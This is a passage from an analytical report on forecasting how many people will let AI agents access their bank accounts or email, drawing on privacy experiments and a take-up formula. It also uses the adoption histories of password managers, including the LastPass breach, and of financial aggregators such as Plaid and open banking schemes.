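False reassurance may also play a part. In the MIT experiment, students gave up data more easily after reading reassuring information that had no bearing on the risk. The FCA asked survey respondents what they could do if a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT gave them bad investment advice. Among those who used AI for personal finance, 41% chose at least one form of redress that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of the whole sample. False confidence may lead people to use AI, or users may assume that a product they like comes with protection.

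Other people may have given up on protecting their data. Solove calls resignation a rational response, because nobody can keep track of what thousands of organisations do with their data. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call the feeling "digital resignation" and argue that companies cultivate it. Someone who assumes that a dozen databases already contain his purchases has little reason to object to one more. Resignation probably matters less for account access than for most data, because people can still prevent access by refusing it. Dana can keep her bank balance from ChatGPT by not connecting her account.

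Effort also affects what people do, and refusing account access is usually easier than granting it. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Refusing takes one tap, and many people refuse. The same people had put up with tracking for years when stopping it meant finding a setting, so their earlier behaviour was weak evidence of what they wanted.

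People don't always refuse when refusing is easy, though. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomised the design of websites' cookie consent banners. When the design didn't steer them, visitors accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks made visitors much more likely to choose one that was easier to reach, and many closed the banner without choosing anything.

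Most of the experiments made disclosing about as easy as withholding, but connecting a bank account takes several screens and a login, and someone who does nothing stays unconnected. For this reason alone, the experiments probably overstate how many people who say they would refuse will go on to connect a bank account. Giving access to an inbox is easier, since a person already signed in to Google may only need to choose an account and approve the permissions. Companies can also reduce the effort by offering the connection during a task, when the person wants the result.

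Surveys may inflate refusals by reminding people about privacy. Marreiros, Vlassopoulos and colleagues found that participants disclosed less identifying information after reading about privacy, even when what they read was favourable. Their explanation is that people have privacy concerns but don't think about them until something brings them to mind. A survey question about AI and bank data could easily do this, while a cheerful button in an app might not. But a consent screen that lists everything an agent can read is also a reminder, at least until people have seen so many that they stop reading them.

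The wish to give a socially desirable answer may also widen the gap between what people say and what they do. The psychologist Steven Sherman found in 1980 that people overpredict how often they will do socially desirable things and underpredict undesirable ones. Refusing to let an AI look at your bank account probably sounds prudent to most people, so some may say they would refuse because it seems like the sensible answer.

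### From a yes to a working connection

People who are willing to give an agent access still have to act, while those who refuse need do nothing more. In a 2016 review of research on the gap between intention and behaviour, the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

Half may be too low for connecting an account, which takes a few minutes rather than the repeated effort of, say, an exercise plan. It may also be too high, because the FCA asked whether people "would be willing" to give access, and people can be willing to do something without planning to do it.

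Marketing researchers have studied the same gap for purchases. In 2007, Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta found that intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, better over short periods than long ones, and better for particular brands than for whole product categories. Intentions were also more predictive when people compared several products than when they judged one alone.

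The FCA's question does badly on all these points. It asked about an unnamed AI by itself and gave no date, and few respondents had ever given an AI this kind of access. More encouragingly, intentions predict how many people try a product better than they predict its total sales, and take-up is close to a count of people who try something. A forecaster should still allow a wide range for the fraction of willing people who will connect, though this evidence doesn't prove that the fraction will be below half.

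To connect an account, a willing person has to come across an offer from a service that works with their bank, decide to accept it, and get through the login. If 93% of people pass each of these three steps, about 80% end up connected. If 67% pass each step, only about 30% do. Reaching 80% looks hard because some willing people will never see an offer they like, and others will lose interest when the bank asks for a password they have forgotten.

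### The take-up formula

Both corrections fit into one formula:

take-up = (yes share × a) + (undecided share × b) + (no share × c)

Here a is the fraction of people answering yes who later connect an account, and b and c are the same fractions for people who were undecided and people who said no. All three depend on the question asked and on the date, since more people will have connected after five years than after one. When asked the FCA's plain access question, 13% said yes, 17% were undecided and 70% said no. With those shares, the formula estimates how many UK adults with an everyday bank account will give an AI real-time access to their financial data.

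The fractions in the next table are assumptions meant to span a wide range of plausible outcomes. Nobody measured them for AI agents.

| Answer | Share | Low fraction | Adds to take-up | High fraction | Adds to take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 13% | a = 0.3 | 3.9 points | a = 0.8 | 10.4 points |
| Undecided | 17% | b = 0.05 | 0.85 points | b = 0.4 | 6.8 points |
| No | 70% | c = 0.01 | 0.7 points | c = 0.25 | 17.5 points |
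| Total | 100% | | about 5% | | about 35% |

In the low case, most of the people who connect had told the pollster yes. In the high case, half had said no. They outnumber those who said yes by 17.5 to 10.4, even though someone who said no is less than a third as likely to connect as someone who said yes.

The size of the refusing group also makes c the most important fraction to get right. Starting from the low case, raising a from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 6.5 points to take-up, and raising b from 0.05 to 0.4 adds about 6. Raising c from 0.01 to 0.25 adds almost 17, more than the other two combined. An error of 0.1 in a changes the forecast by 1.3 points, while the same error in c changes it by 7.

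The corrections can also cancel each other out. If a is 0.5, b is 0.15 and c is 0.05, take-up comes to 12.6%, almost exactly the 13% who said yes, even though nearly half of the people who connect hadn't said yes. These values are assumptions too, but they show how someone who used the survey figure as a forecast could be right by luck.

The three fractions are not independent. A more useful product, an easier login or a long period without bad news would probably raise all three, and a scandal would lower them all. Results near the ends of the range are therefore more likely than they would be if each fraction varied independently.

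Take-up counts everyone who has ever connected an account, so to get the rate on a stated date, a forecaster has to multiply it by the share who are still connected. If a fifth have disconnected, the high case falls from 35% to 28%. According to *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (Martin, 2020), people keep strong expectations of privacy after they disclose something, which is one reason to expect some to disconnect.

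The right values of *a* and *c* also depend on the survey question. If a forecaster starts from the 24% who would use the account-watching service, *a* should be lower, because many of them said only "probably". If the description of the service has already persuaded some people who refused access in general, *c* should be lower too, or the forecast will count their change of mind twice.

### How large c could be

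The high value of 0.25 is close to the 26% of privacy fundamentalists who gave Luci a home address. This is the best match among the experiments with published numbers, because the group's answers covered their willingness to reveal identifying details such as an address. The match is still rough, since the group had only 50 people and the sampling error runs from about 16% to 40%. Some results in the experiment's smaller groups were also odd. Among shoppers who particularly disliked revealing their identity, 1 in 14 gave an address after reading the gentler privacy statement, compared with 7 in 20 after reading the harsher one.

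Most of the differences between Luci's shop and a bank connection suggest a lower figure for the bank connection. Every shopper saw the address box, but many people who refuse AI access may never get a serious offer. If two-thirds of them do get one, the 26% becomes 17%. A bank connection also keeps supplying new transactions, whereas an address is a single fact that many other people already know. The main reason to expect a higher figure is usefulness, since an agent might save someone money and the fundamentalists got nothing for their addresses.

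The gift card and DVD experiments are weaker evidence about c than they seem, because they don't measure how often a person who has refused something specific later agrees to it. Nearly half of the women who held an anonymous card sold their anonymity for $2, but none of them had first said that they wouldn't. The DVD buyers had said only that they cared about data protection. The experiments do give us reason to doubt a c near zero, since they show that small rewards and starting positions can greatly change what people choose. Norberg, Horne and Horne's comparison comes closer to measuring c and supports a value above zero, although people who disclose more than they predicted haven't necessarily reversed a flat refusal.

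The FCA's results make 0.25 look high for the next few years. About 38% of the people who said no had never used AI, so they would have to start using it before they could connect an account. In another question, 24% of the whole sample said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. If all of them were among the refusers and never changed their minds, 38% of the other refusers, who make up 46% of the sample, would have to connect an account to produce the 17.5 points in the high case. Some will change their minds, though, which makes survey answers hard to use for this forecast.

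At the other end, a c of 0.01 means that only seven in 700 refusers ever connect. That could be right for a forecast one year ahead, but over five years it would require people to be much more consistent about their bank data than they were in any of the privacy experiments. For a bank connection within a year or two, a c in the low or middle single digits of percent seems more plausible than either extreme. The value may be higher for an inbox, because connecting one takes less effort, but the shares of people answering yes, undecided and no would have to come from a survey about email.

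A company with an agent product could measure c by asking 1,000 adults the access question, making them all the same offer and recording who had connected after three months and after a year. About 700 would say no if they resembled the FCA's sample. If 5% of those 700 connected, the sampling error on c would be about 1.6 points either way, adding about 1.1 points of uncertainty to the take-up forecast. The company should also make the offer to a similar group without asking the question first, because thinking about privacy can make people disclose less.

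## What the adoption of password managers shows

Until someone measures how many people who refuse agents access later change their minds, forecasters can base a starting estimate on the adoption of earlier products that needed similar trust. Such a set of past cases is called a reference class, and password managers are an obvious member. They save people effort by storing their usernames and passwords and filling them in on websites, but a single failure could open every account a person has.

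### How far the comparison holds

Pearman, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Pittsburgh for *Why people (don’t) use password managers effectively* (2019). Some of those who avoided password managers gave reasons that people now give for avoiding AI agents. One man feared that anyone who broke the encryption would get all his passwords at once. Two others worried about losing access to everything, for example by forgetting the master password. In a survey for *Studying the Impact of Managers on Password Strength and Reuse* (2017), 38% of people who hadn't installed a separate manager said they didn't trust the company or its software. The same share said they could cope without one.

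Password managers differ most from AI agents in what they do with their access. A password manager fills in a password while its owner is logging in, and the owner does everything after that, including choosing which bills to pay and which emails to delete. Of the three permission levels, this is closest to acting with approval each time, even though the stored passwords would allow far more. The adoption of password managers is therefore good evidence about whether people will hand over their credentials, but weak evidence about whether they will let software use those credentials unsupervised.

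Password managers also require less trust in the company than agents do. LastPass encrypts each customer's passwords on the customer's own device, using a key made from the master password. LastPass never has that key, so it can't read the passwords. A company that runs an agent, however, has to be able to use the access tokens it holds. This difference should make people slower to trust agents, but an agent may also be much more useful, since it might save someone an evening of paperwork rather than some typing.

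Someone who uses a password manager may still keep their most valuable accounts out of it. One of Pearman's participants let Chrome save some passwords but didn't think she would use it for her email or her bank. National surveys count anyone who uses a manager for anything as a user, so their figures probably overstate how many people store their email and bank passwords in one.

### From an eighth to a third of Americans

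The longest series of surveys comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans and Cyber Security* (2017) found that only 12% of online adults in spring 2016 ever used password management software to keep track of their passwords, and 3% relied on it most. Pew later asked all US adults whether they used "a password manager, such as LastPass or iCloud Keychain". The share who said yes rose from 20% in June 2019 to 32% in May 2023 (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, *How Americans View Data Privacy*, 2023).

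Consumer Reports also asks about password managers, in an annual survey that it publishes with Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme. The *2023 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (Aspen Digital, 2023) put use at 37%, and Aspen Digital (2024) put it at 36% a year later. The polling firm Verasight found 35% in May 2024 (*Password managers are the top tool Americans use to guard their browsing*).

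Two commercial sources cover additional years. Security.org, a website that reviews security products, published the *2024 Password Manager Industry Report and Statistics* (2024). Iris (2026), which sells identity protection, asked Americans which protective tools they had access to.

| Date | Source | What people were saying yes to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | Pew Research Center | Ever use password management software (online adults only) | 12% |
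| June 2019 | McClain and colleagues | Use a manager "such as LastPass or iCloud Keychain" | 20% |
| May 2023 | McClain and colleagues | Same question | 32% |
| May 2023 | Aspen Digital | Use a manager to create and store passwords automatically | 37% |
| Spring 2024 | Aspen Digital | Use a manager to create and store strong passwords | 36% |
| May 2024 | Verasight | Use a manager when browsing online | 35% |
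| 2022, 2023, 2024 | *2024 Password Manager Industry Report and Statistics* (review site) | Use a manager, chosen from a list of methods | 21%, 34%, 36% |
| 2026 | Iris (vendor) | Have access to a manager | 43% |

The 2019 and 2023 surveys are the easiest to compare because Pew kept the question the same and barely changed the answer options. Between them, use grew from 20% to 32%, or about three points a year. The rise from 12% in 2016 to 20% in 2019 is harder to interpret. In 2016 Pew listed saving passwords in a browser as a separate method, and 18% of online adults said they did it. By 2019 the question named iCloud Keychain, which comes with Apple's devices, so some people who would have said no in 2016 could now say yes. Pew had also switched from surveying online adults to surveying all adults, which lowers the 2019 figure slightly.

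Figures from different pollsters are too inconsistent to show a trend. Pew and Consumer Reports got results five points apart in the same month, more than chance would explain. The Security.org series looks the least reliable. It rose 13 points in one year, as much as Pew's did in four, and the share of people who told Security.org that they memorise their passwords went from 41% to 51% between 2023 and 2024. The Iris figure doesn't belong in the trend, because people can have access to a manager through an employer or a phone and never open it.

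All this growth came years after password managers first appeared. Researchers were already testing the usability of two of them in 2006, so the product was at least ten years old when Pew found 12% of online adults using it, at least 13 when a fifth of adults used it, and at least 17 when a third did.

Younger people were more likely to use password managers. In Pew's 2023 survey, 49% of adults under 30 used one, compared with 37% of those aged 30 to 49 and a quarter or fewer of those over 50. The FCA found that willingness to use AI money services fell with age in a similar way. Privacy concern made little difference to password manager use. Among people who were very concerned about what companies do with their data, 30% used a manager, compared with 34% of the somewhat concerned and 33% of the rest. Some worried people can see a manager as protection while others see it as a risk, so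 the two reactions may cancel out.

### How much of the growth came from defaults

To use a standalone password manager such as LastPass or 1Password, a person has to choose and install it, and the full set of features often costs money. Google and Apple build their own managers into browsers and phones, which offer to save a password as soon as someone types it.

Pearman and colleagues deliberately recruited both kinds of user. Of their 30 participants, 12 relied mainly on a built-in manager, seven had installed a separate one, nine used no password tool and two had unusual systems of their own. Nine of the 12 built-in users remembered the software offering to save their passwords. Seven of those nine had accepted quickly and gave no other particular reason for using it. One woman declined until a day when she felt "lazy", and another until her friends told her they liked it. None of the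 12 said they had started using a manager for security. The seven who had installed one cared more about security, and five of them had technical jobs.

The prompts didn't persuade everyone. One woman who used no password manager couldn't tell whether Google or the website was asking to save her password, and gave that as a reason to refuse. Six of the nine people without a password manager had security concerns, while three thought they had too few accounts, or accounts of too little value, to need one.

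These interviews explain how people come to use a password manager, but they can't show how common each route is, because the sample was small, mostly well educated and heavy on technical workers. Later surveys support the role of convenience. Munyendo, Mayer and Aviv (2023), in *I just stopped using one and started using the other*, screened 412 US users and found that browser-based managers were the most common, mostly because they were convenient. Mayer, Munyendo and colleagues, in *Why Users (Don’t) Use Password Managers at a Large Educational Institution*, surveyed 277 staff and students at a private US university and found that 77% used a manager. That is about twice the national figure, so a forecast based on a university or a technology firm could be badly wrong about everyone else.

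Security.org also asked password manager users which one they mainly used, so its data allow a rough estimate of how much growth came from defaults. In 2021, 8% named Google's and 7% named Apple's. By 2024, 32% named Google's, and the two companies together had more than half.

- In 2021, if about 20% of adults used a manager, Google and Apple's 15% of those users made up 3% of all adults.
- In 2024, 36% of adults used one, and more than half of 36% is over 18% of all adults.
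- Total use therefore grew by 16 points, of which Google and Apple supplied at least 15. All other managers together went from 17% of adults to under 18%.

On these figures, nearly all the growth came from defaults. The estimate is imprecise, since only a few hundred people in each survey would have used a password manager. But it is safe to say that most of the growth came from defaults, because Google and Apple would still account for three-quarters of it if their true share of users in 2021 had been 30%, twice the reported share.

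Some of the growth may come from people who had saved passwords in Chrome for years but started calling this a password manager only when Google did. Four of the 12 users of built-in password managers in Pearman's study didn't know the term. This confusion seems to be widespread. In Pew's 2023 survey, 58% of adults saved passwords in their browser at least sometimes, but only 32% said they used a password manager, so at least 26% saved passwords this way without considering themselves users of one.

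### The LastPass breach

In August 2022 an attacker broke into a LastPass developer's laptop and copied source code that contained an encrypted key to the company's backups. LastPass kept the means to decrypt that key in its own password manager, in a senior engineer's work vault. The attacker got into the engineer's home computer through a flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program, and recorded the engineer's master password. That password opened both the engineer's personal and work vaults, because LastPass let its staff link them. The attacker used a stolen trusted-device cookie to get past the second login check.

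The attacker copied the customer backup between 19 August and 22 September. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) lists what the attacker took from UK customers:

- the email and IP addresses of about 1.63 million people, in readable form
- the phone numbers of about 248,000, the names of 160,000 and the home addresses of 118,000
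- the vaults of about 1.2 million people, with the passwords and notes still encrypted but the website addresses readable.

LastPass didn't tell customers until 22 December that copies of their vaults had been stolen. It said that guessing a master password would take millions of years if the customer had followed its default settings, but advised people with weaker master passwords to consider changing the passwords they had stored. Cancelling a LastPass account would not have affected the stolen copy.

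How much people lost is still unclear. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had decrypted the vaults or that customers had suffered material harm. But TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reported that researchers had linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach, and ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reported that customers were still feeling its effects in December 2024. These accounts could both be true, because an attacker with a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years without LastPass being able to detect it. A correct guess would be noticed only when something was stolen elsewhere, and it is then hard to prove where the thief got the password.

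LastPass's reputation suffered badly after the breach. *Breaking the Vault* (2025) recounts that Wired and CNET removed it from their lists of the best password managers. The Forbes writer Davey Winder told readers to switch, though he blamed the company's poor communication more than the breach. Help Net Security's *Never use your master password as a password on other accounts* reported that LastPass's popularity had fallen sharply.

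However, few of LastPass's British customers closed their accounts. According to the ICO, about 37,500 did so between 30 November 2022 and 13 December 2023, out of roughly 1.6 million with personal or family accounts. That is 2.3%, and it includes people who would have left anyway. Only 150 customers contacted LastPass to cancel and gave the breach as their reason. The share who stopped using LastPass is probably higher than 2.3%, because someone who moves to another manager can leave the old account open.

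Adoption of password managers as a whole shows no sign of a reversal. Pew's 32% and Consumer Reports' 37% both date from May 2023, five months after customers learned that their vaults had been stolen. Neither pollster has a figure from just before the breach, so a brief dip can't be ruled out. Growth seems to have slowed afterwards. Consumer Reports' figure slipped from 37% to 36% over the next year, but with about 2,000 people in each survey, the true change could be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of two.

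The breach may have contributed to the slowdown. Password managers may also have been approaching their ceiling, the share of a population that would eventually adopt a product under stated conditions. Passkeys, which let people log in without a password, may also have reduced the need for managers. Consumer Reports' *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025) describes passkey adoption as surprisingly high.

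An earlier Pew result also suggests that bad experiences change habits less than one might expect. In 2016, 15% of people who had suffered data theft used a password manager, compared with 12% of all online adults. One of Pearman's participants did change every password after someone broke into her email and a store account. Several others said they saw no reason to change because nothing bad had happened to them yet. Most LastPass customers were probably in the same position, since they had read about a theft but hadn't lost anything they could see.

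### Using the case in a forecast

The growth of three points a year that Pew found is a sensible starting estimate for a product that asks people to hand over credentials. A forecast that the delegation rate for inboxes will rise by 20 points in two years assumes more than three times that pace, so it needs a specific reason. One good reason would be that the agent is the default option. Google and Apple's password managers gained about five points a year between 2021 and 2024, according to Security.org, while all the others stayed flat.

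A forecaster should therefore find out how the agent will reach people before choosing a growth rate. If people have to look for a connection in a settings menu, the installed managers are the better guide, and growth may stall once the enthusiasts have joined. If the agent offers to connect an account in the middle of a task, the built-in managers are the better comparison. Even then, five points a year may be too fast for a bank connection, which takes several screens rather than the one click needed to save a password. It may be too slow for an inbox if the email provider supplies the agent and switches it on for everyone. The question's resolution rules need to cover that case, since millions of people could be counted without having chosen to give the agent access.

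Defaults also make surveys a less reliable measure of current adoption. If a quarter of adults save passwords in a browser without thinking of themselves as using a password manager, many people with a built-in agent may tell pollsters they don't use one. Asking people whether any software can read or answer their email would work better than asking about "AI agents".

The LastPass figures suggest that a breach would lose a product few of its users in the first year. Suppose that 10% of adults have an inbox connected to an agent, and 30% of those use the breached product. If 2.3% of its users leave and none of them moves to a rival, the delegation rate falls by only 0.07 percentage points. If ten times as many leave, it falls by 0.7 points. Slower growth could easily matter more. If the rate had been rising by three points a year, a one-year pause would leave it three points lower than expected.

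The drop could be much larger with agents. The LastPass thefts were slow and hard to trace, while a compromised agent could send embarrassing emails to everyone a person knows within an hour. People could also give up the agent and go back to reading their own mail, whereas they can't stop using passwords. An email provider that lost confidence in an agent could cancel all of its access tokens in a day, and the delegation rate would then depend on how many people bothered to reconnect.

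## What the adoption of financial aggregators shows

Financial aggregators resemble AI agents more closely than password managers do, because they give outside software continuing access to people's accounts. They have existed for more than 25 years, long enough to show how fast this kind of access spread, what people wanted from it and how many let it lapse.

### From Yodlee to Plaid

Yodlee, which started in 1999, was one of the first companies to gather a person's balances from several banks on a single page. It sold the service mainly to banks and websites, which offered it under their own names, so many users probably never heard of Yodlee. By 2001 account aggregation was common enough for a US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to publish guidance on it.

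Mint brought the idea to a wider public in 2007 with a free budgeting website that sorted people's spending into categories. At first it relied on Yodlee's connections. Intuit bought Mint for $170 million in 2009 and claimed it had over 20 million users by 2016, but Bloomberg put Mint's active users at about 3.6 million in 2021. The larger number probably includes everyone who had ever signed up. Intuit closed Mint in March 2024 and steered the remaining users to Credit Karma, another Intuit product.

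Plaid sold other apps a way to connect to their users' bank accounts. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, recounts that Plaid's founders, Zach Perret and William Hockey, pitched the idea to 70 investors and none were interested. In 2013 they won a hackathon with Rambler, an app that mapped people's spending, and the technology behind it became Plaid. Venmo was an early customer, and investing apps such as Robinhood followed. Venmo's users connected a bank account to pay friends, for example to split a restaurant bill, rather than to look at their finances as Mint's users had.

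### Screen scraping and the move to tokens

For most of this history aggregators relied on screen scraping, which worked as follows:

1. The customer typed their bank username and password into the app, often on a screen that carried the bank's logo.
2. The app passed them to the aggregator, which stored them.
3. The aggregator's software logged in to the bank's website as the customer. If the bank sent a code or asked a security question, the app asked the customer for the answer.
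4. The software opened the account pages, copied the balances and transactions, and converted them into a format the app could use.
5. It logged in again whenever the app needed fresh data, until the customer changed the password or the bank blocked it.

The apps mostly read the accounts, although the password would also have let them make payments. *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025), a conference paper from the Australian Treasury, reports that when a bank changed its website, the disruption to businesses that relied on scraping could last days or even weeks. Australian customers who shared a password also broke their bank's terms and risked losing their protection under the national payments code.

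Token-based connections, in which the customer logs in with the bank itself, have replaced much of this. The aggregator uses the token to request data through an API (application programming interface), a channel the bank provides for other companies' software. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a nonprofit whose members include banks and app companies, maintains a common standard for these APIs in the US and Canada.

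Scraping is still in use. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, described it as common. As late as June 2026, Alkami, which supplies banks with online banking software, was moving its Yodlee connections to the FDX standard, according to *Alkami Advances Open Banking Connectivity Through FDX API Integration with Yodlee* (Wilson, 2026).

### Accounts, connections and people

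The CFPB calculated in 2024 that at least 100 million Americans had authorised another company to access their account data, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFPB Issues Final Open Banking Rule*. That is nearly two in five adults. It is the best US estimate of how many people have given such access, but it counts everyone who has ever done so, including those who have since stopped.

Plaid's numbers are larger because they mostly count accounts. Plaid's *2025 year in review* mentions "hundreds of millions of linked bank accounts". Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the total at 500 million, representing 40% of US bank account holders. If that 40% is about 100 million people, they average five linked accounts each, though the total may count a checking account twice if its owner linked it to both Venmo and Robinhood. PYMNTS's *Half of US Consumers Use Plaid’s Payments Tech* relayed a Bloomberg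 report from January 2025 that at least half of all Americans had used Plaid in some way. That figure came from a single unnamed source and could include people who verified one account in 2016 and never used Plaid again.

The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) publishes the most regular US series. It counted 42 million accounts in October 2022 (Financial Data Exchange), 76 million in March 2024 (Financial Data Exchange, 2024) and 114 million a year later (Financial Data Exchange, *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard*, 2025). This growth overstates new adoption, because many of the accounts that FDX's releases describe as having "transitioned" to its standard were already connected by scraping. The unit is also uncertain, since FDX called the 76 million "consumer accounts" at the time but compared them with "customer connections" a year later.

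In the UK, nine large banks report on the use of open banking, the British system for sharing account data and making payments through outside companies. Open Banking Limited (OBL), which oversees it, announced 15.16 million "users" in July 2025, equivalent to nearly one in three adults. But the figure counts connections, because OBL can't identify people who use more than one brand, as it notes in a footnote. It also includes businesses. If the average user had 1.5 connections, there would be about 10 million users, at most 18% of adults.

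The UK total also mixes payments with data access. NoCash, a payments news site, reported that users of data services made up 75% of the total in 2021, and that payment users made up 55% by July 2025. FF News' *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone* gives a total of about 4.5 million at the start of 2022. If nobody used both kinds of service, data connections only doubled from about 3.4 million then to 6.8 million by July 2025, while payment connections rose from about 1.1 million to 8.3 million.

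Australia's Consumer Data Right (CDR), which the major banks joined in July 2020, started much more slowly. Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024) found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The Australian Banking Association commissioned the review, and its members wanted lighter rules after the industry had spent an estimated A$1.5 billion on the scheme. But the figures come from the banks' own records and count customers separately from arrangements (174,000 customers had 197,000 arrangements). Use has since grown quickly. Retail Banker International's *Australia adds non-bank lenders to CDR framework* reported over 1.3 million users in July 2026, up about 135% in a year. That is about 6% of adults, although the scheme also covers energy, so some users may have shared only their electricity data.

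| Country | Date | What the source counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | October 2022 | Accounts on the FDX standard | 42 million |
| US and Canada | March 2024 | Accounts on the FDX standard | 76 million |
| US and Canada | April 2025 | "Customer connections" on the FDX standard | 114 million |
| US | October 2024 | People who had ever authorised access | At least 100 million |
| UK | January 2022 | Connections | 5 million |
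| UK | July 2025 | Connections | 15.16 million |
| UK | June 2026 | Connections | 18.81 million |
| Australia | End of 2023 | Bank customers with active data sharing | 174,000 |
| Australia | July 2026 | People using the scheme | Over 1.3 million |

The latest UK figure from Open Banking Limited was about 800,000 connections (4.2%) lower than the month before. Its milestones refer to active users, so some of those connections may still work but not have been used that month.

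### Why similar technology spread at different speeds

Legal duties on banks don't explain the differences well. The UK and Australia both required their big banks to share data. The US had no such requirement in force, but aggregators there still reached at least 100 million people. From the start, American aggregators could scrape data from almost any bank, so app companies didn't have to wait for the banks to build anything.

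What people could do with a connection explains more. In the UK they could pay with it, and shops and the tax office had their own reasons to offer the option. *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* (2026), from the industry body The Payments Association, predicts that merchants will drive further growth because they gain from lower fees and faster settlement. It gives the example of Amazon, whose British customers can now place an order and approve the payment in their banking app. In Australia's scheme people could share data but not make payments. The two most popular apps, Frollo and WeMoney, both offered budgeting tools and together accounted for half of the arrangements that Accenture could trace to an app.

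Australia also made consent harder to give. The Treasury paper says consent had to be express, informed, specific to a purpose and limited in time, and that these requirements contributed to the "significant proportion" of customers who started the process without finishing it. Others dropped out at the bank's login. Once consent ended, companies had to delete or anonymise the data they had received and anything they had derived from it, which put off some lenders. Scraping remained legal and had fewer restrictions, so many Australians shared their bank data that way and never appeared in the CDR figures.

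A general reluctance to try new technology is a less likely explanation. Accenture notes that 10% of Australian users had adopted mobile wallets by 2019, three years after Apple Pay arrived.

The later surge in CDR use came after the government announced plans to simplify the scheme, as described in InnovationAus' *Consumer data right ‘reset’ to reduce compliance costs, lift uptake*. The timing suggests that the plans contributed, but more useful apps could have had the same effect. A forecast that extended the trend in Accenture's 2024 report, which described "early signs of decelerating growth", would have been badly wrong within two years.

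### What users knew about the access they gave

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by 24 financial institutions, surveyed American bank customers in 2018, 2019 and 2021. Banks compete with financial apps, so they have an interest in making the apps look careless with data. The later parts of the 2021 survey also told respondents about data collection before asking how they felt about it. The survey's questions about what people already knew are more useful because they don't depend on that prompting.

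The Clearing House's *2021 Consumer Survey* (2021) included 2,013 people who used financial apps. Of these, 73% didn't know that the apps had access to their bank username and password, although signing up had involved typing them in. On average, 77% hadn't read all the terms and conditions of the apps they used. Asked how long an app could reach their data, they answered as follows:

| When access ends | Share of app users |
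|---|---|
| When the user revokes the login credentials | 23% |
| When the user closes the app | 22% |
| When the user deletes the app | 15% |
| Never | 21% |
| Don't know | 19% |

The Clearing House treated the first answer as correct, which makes users look slightly worse informed than they were, because "never" is nearly right for someone who never changes a password. The 37% who believed that closing or deleting the app ends access were more clearly mistaken. Experience doesn't seem to have helped, since the share giving the first answer was 24% in 2018, according to CU Times' *Consumers Look to Credit Unions, Banks for Fintech* (2018), and 21% in The Clearing House's *New Research Reveals Most Consumers Unaware of Financial Data Collection Practices* (2019).

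Learning the facts worried people but didn't make most of them want to leave. In 2021, the share confident that their information was private fell from 73% to 50% during the survey, but only 40% said they were less likely to keep using the apps, down 13 points from 2019. Fewer would have actually disconnected, since people who say they are less likely to keep using an app may still keep using it.

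App users made similar complaints in lawsuits filed in California from 2020. They alleged that Plaid's login screens imitated those of their banks, making them think they were giving their passwords to the bank. They also alleged that Plaid collected far more data than their apps needed, including years of transactions. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million, delete some of the data and explain its role more clearly. A judge approved the settlement in July 2022. No court ruled on whether the claims were true, but The Clearing House also warned that bank logos and colour schemes on login screens misled customers.

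The case affected most people who had linked an account through Plaid. The class had about 98 million members, so the payment came to roughly 59 cents each before legal fees. FDX's count of accounts kept rising, but it can't show how many people left Plaid.

Surveys could undercount delegation, because a person who has deleted a budgeting app may honestly report having no bank connection while the aggregator still has a working token.

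### Connecting an account to get something else done

Most users connected a bank account as a step in a task they had already started. Someone who wanted to pay a friend reached a screen asking for a bank, chose theirs and carried on. Users seldom had to decide separately whether a data company should hold their transaction history. In the UK, payments grew much faster than data services, which fits this account. Anton Joachim, a data scientist at OBL, writes that millions of British people use open banking "whether they realise it or not" (Joachim 2025, *2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users*).

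The 2021 Clearing House survey also found a difference between payment and budgeting apps. In the previous year, 78% of respondents had used PayPal, 51% Cash App and 48% Venmo, compared with 16% for Mint. Another 43% had used Mint before but not in the past year, compared with 17% for PayPal. The total of 59% who had ever used Mint seems too high for all app users, so the percentages may leave out people who hadn't heard of it. Even so, many more people had stopped using Mint than PayPal, probably because people keep needing to make payments but can lose interest in a chart of their spending after a month or two.

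People's stated concerns didn't stop them either. In the 2018 survey, two-thirds of app users were very or extremely concerned about data privacy, but ABA Banking Journal reported that only 22% would refuse to give up their bank login if refusing meant they couldn't use a particular app. By contrast, 70% said no to the FCA's plain access question. The two samples aren't comparable, since the Americans already used financial apps, but the Americans also knew from the question that refusing would mean losing the use of an app.

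Another explanation for the success of payment apps is that people join Venmo because their friends use it, while Mint is useful to people whether or not their friends use it. Some of the difference in adoption therefore comes from social pressure, which won't help an agent that sorts out someone's subscriptions. Australia provides some evidence that doesn't depend on friends. Few people there agreed to a standalone request for their data, but the difficult consent process may have been just as much to blame.

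Companies are already building access requests into conversations with AI. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes an agent that helps borrowers with a loan application. If a borrower's credit score is too low, the agent can ask to connect their bank account, then check their income and spending and continue the application in the same chat. Most borrowers who get that far probably want the loan enough to agree. A forecaster must decide whether to count this as giving an AI agent access to an account, because the agent works for the lender and acts only partly on the borrower's behalf.

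### Who pays for the data

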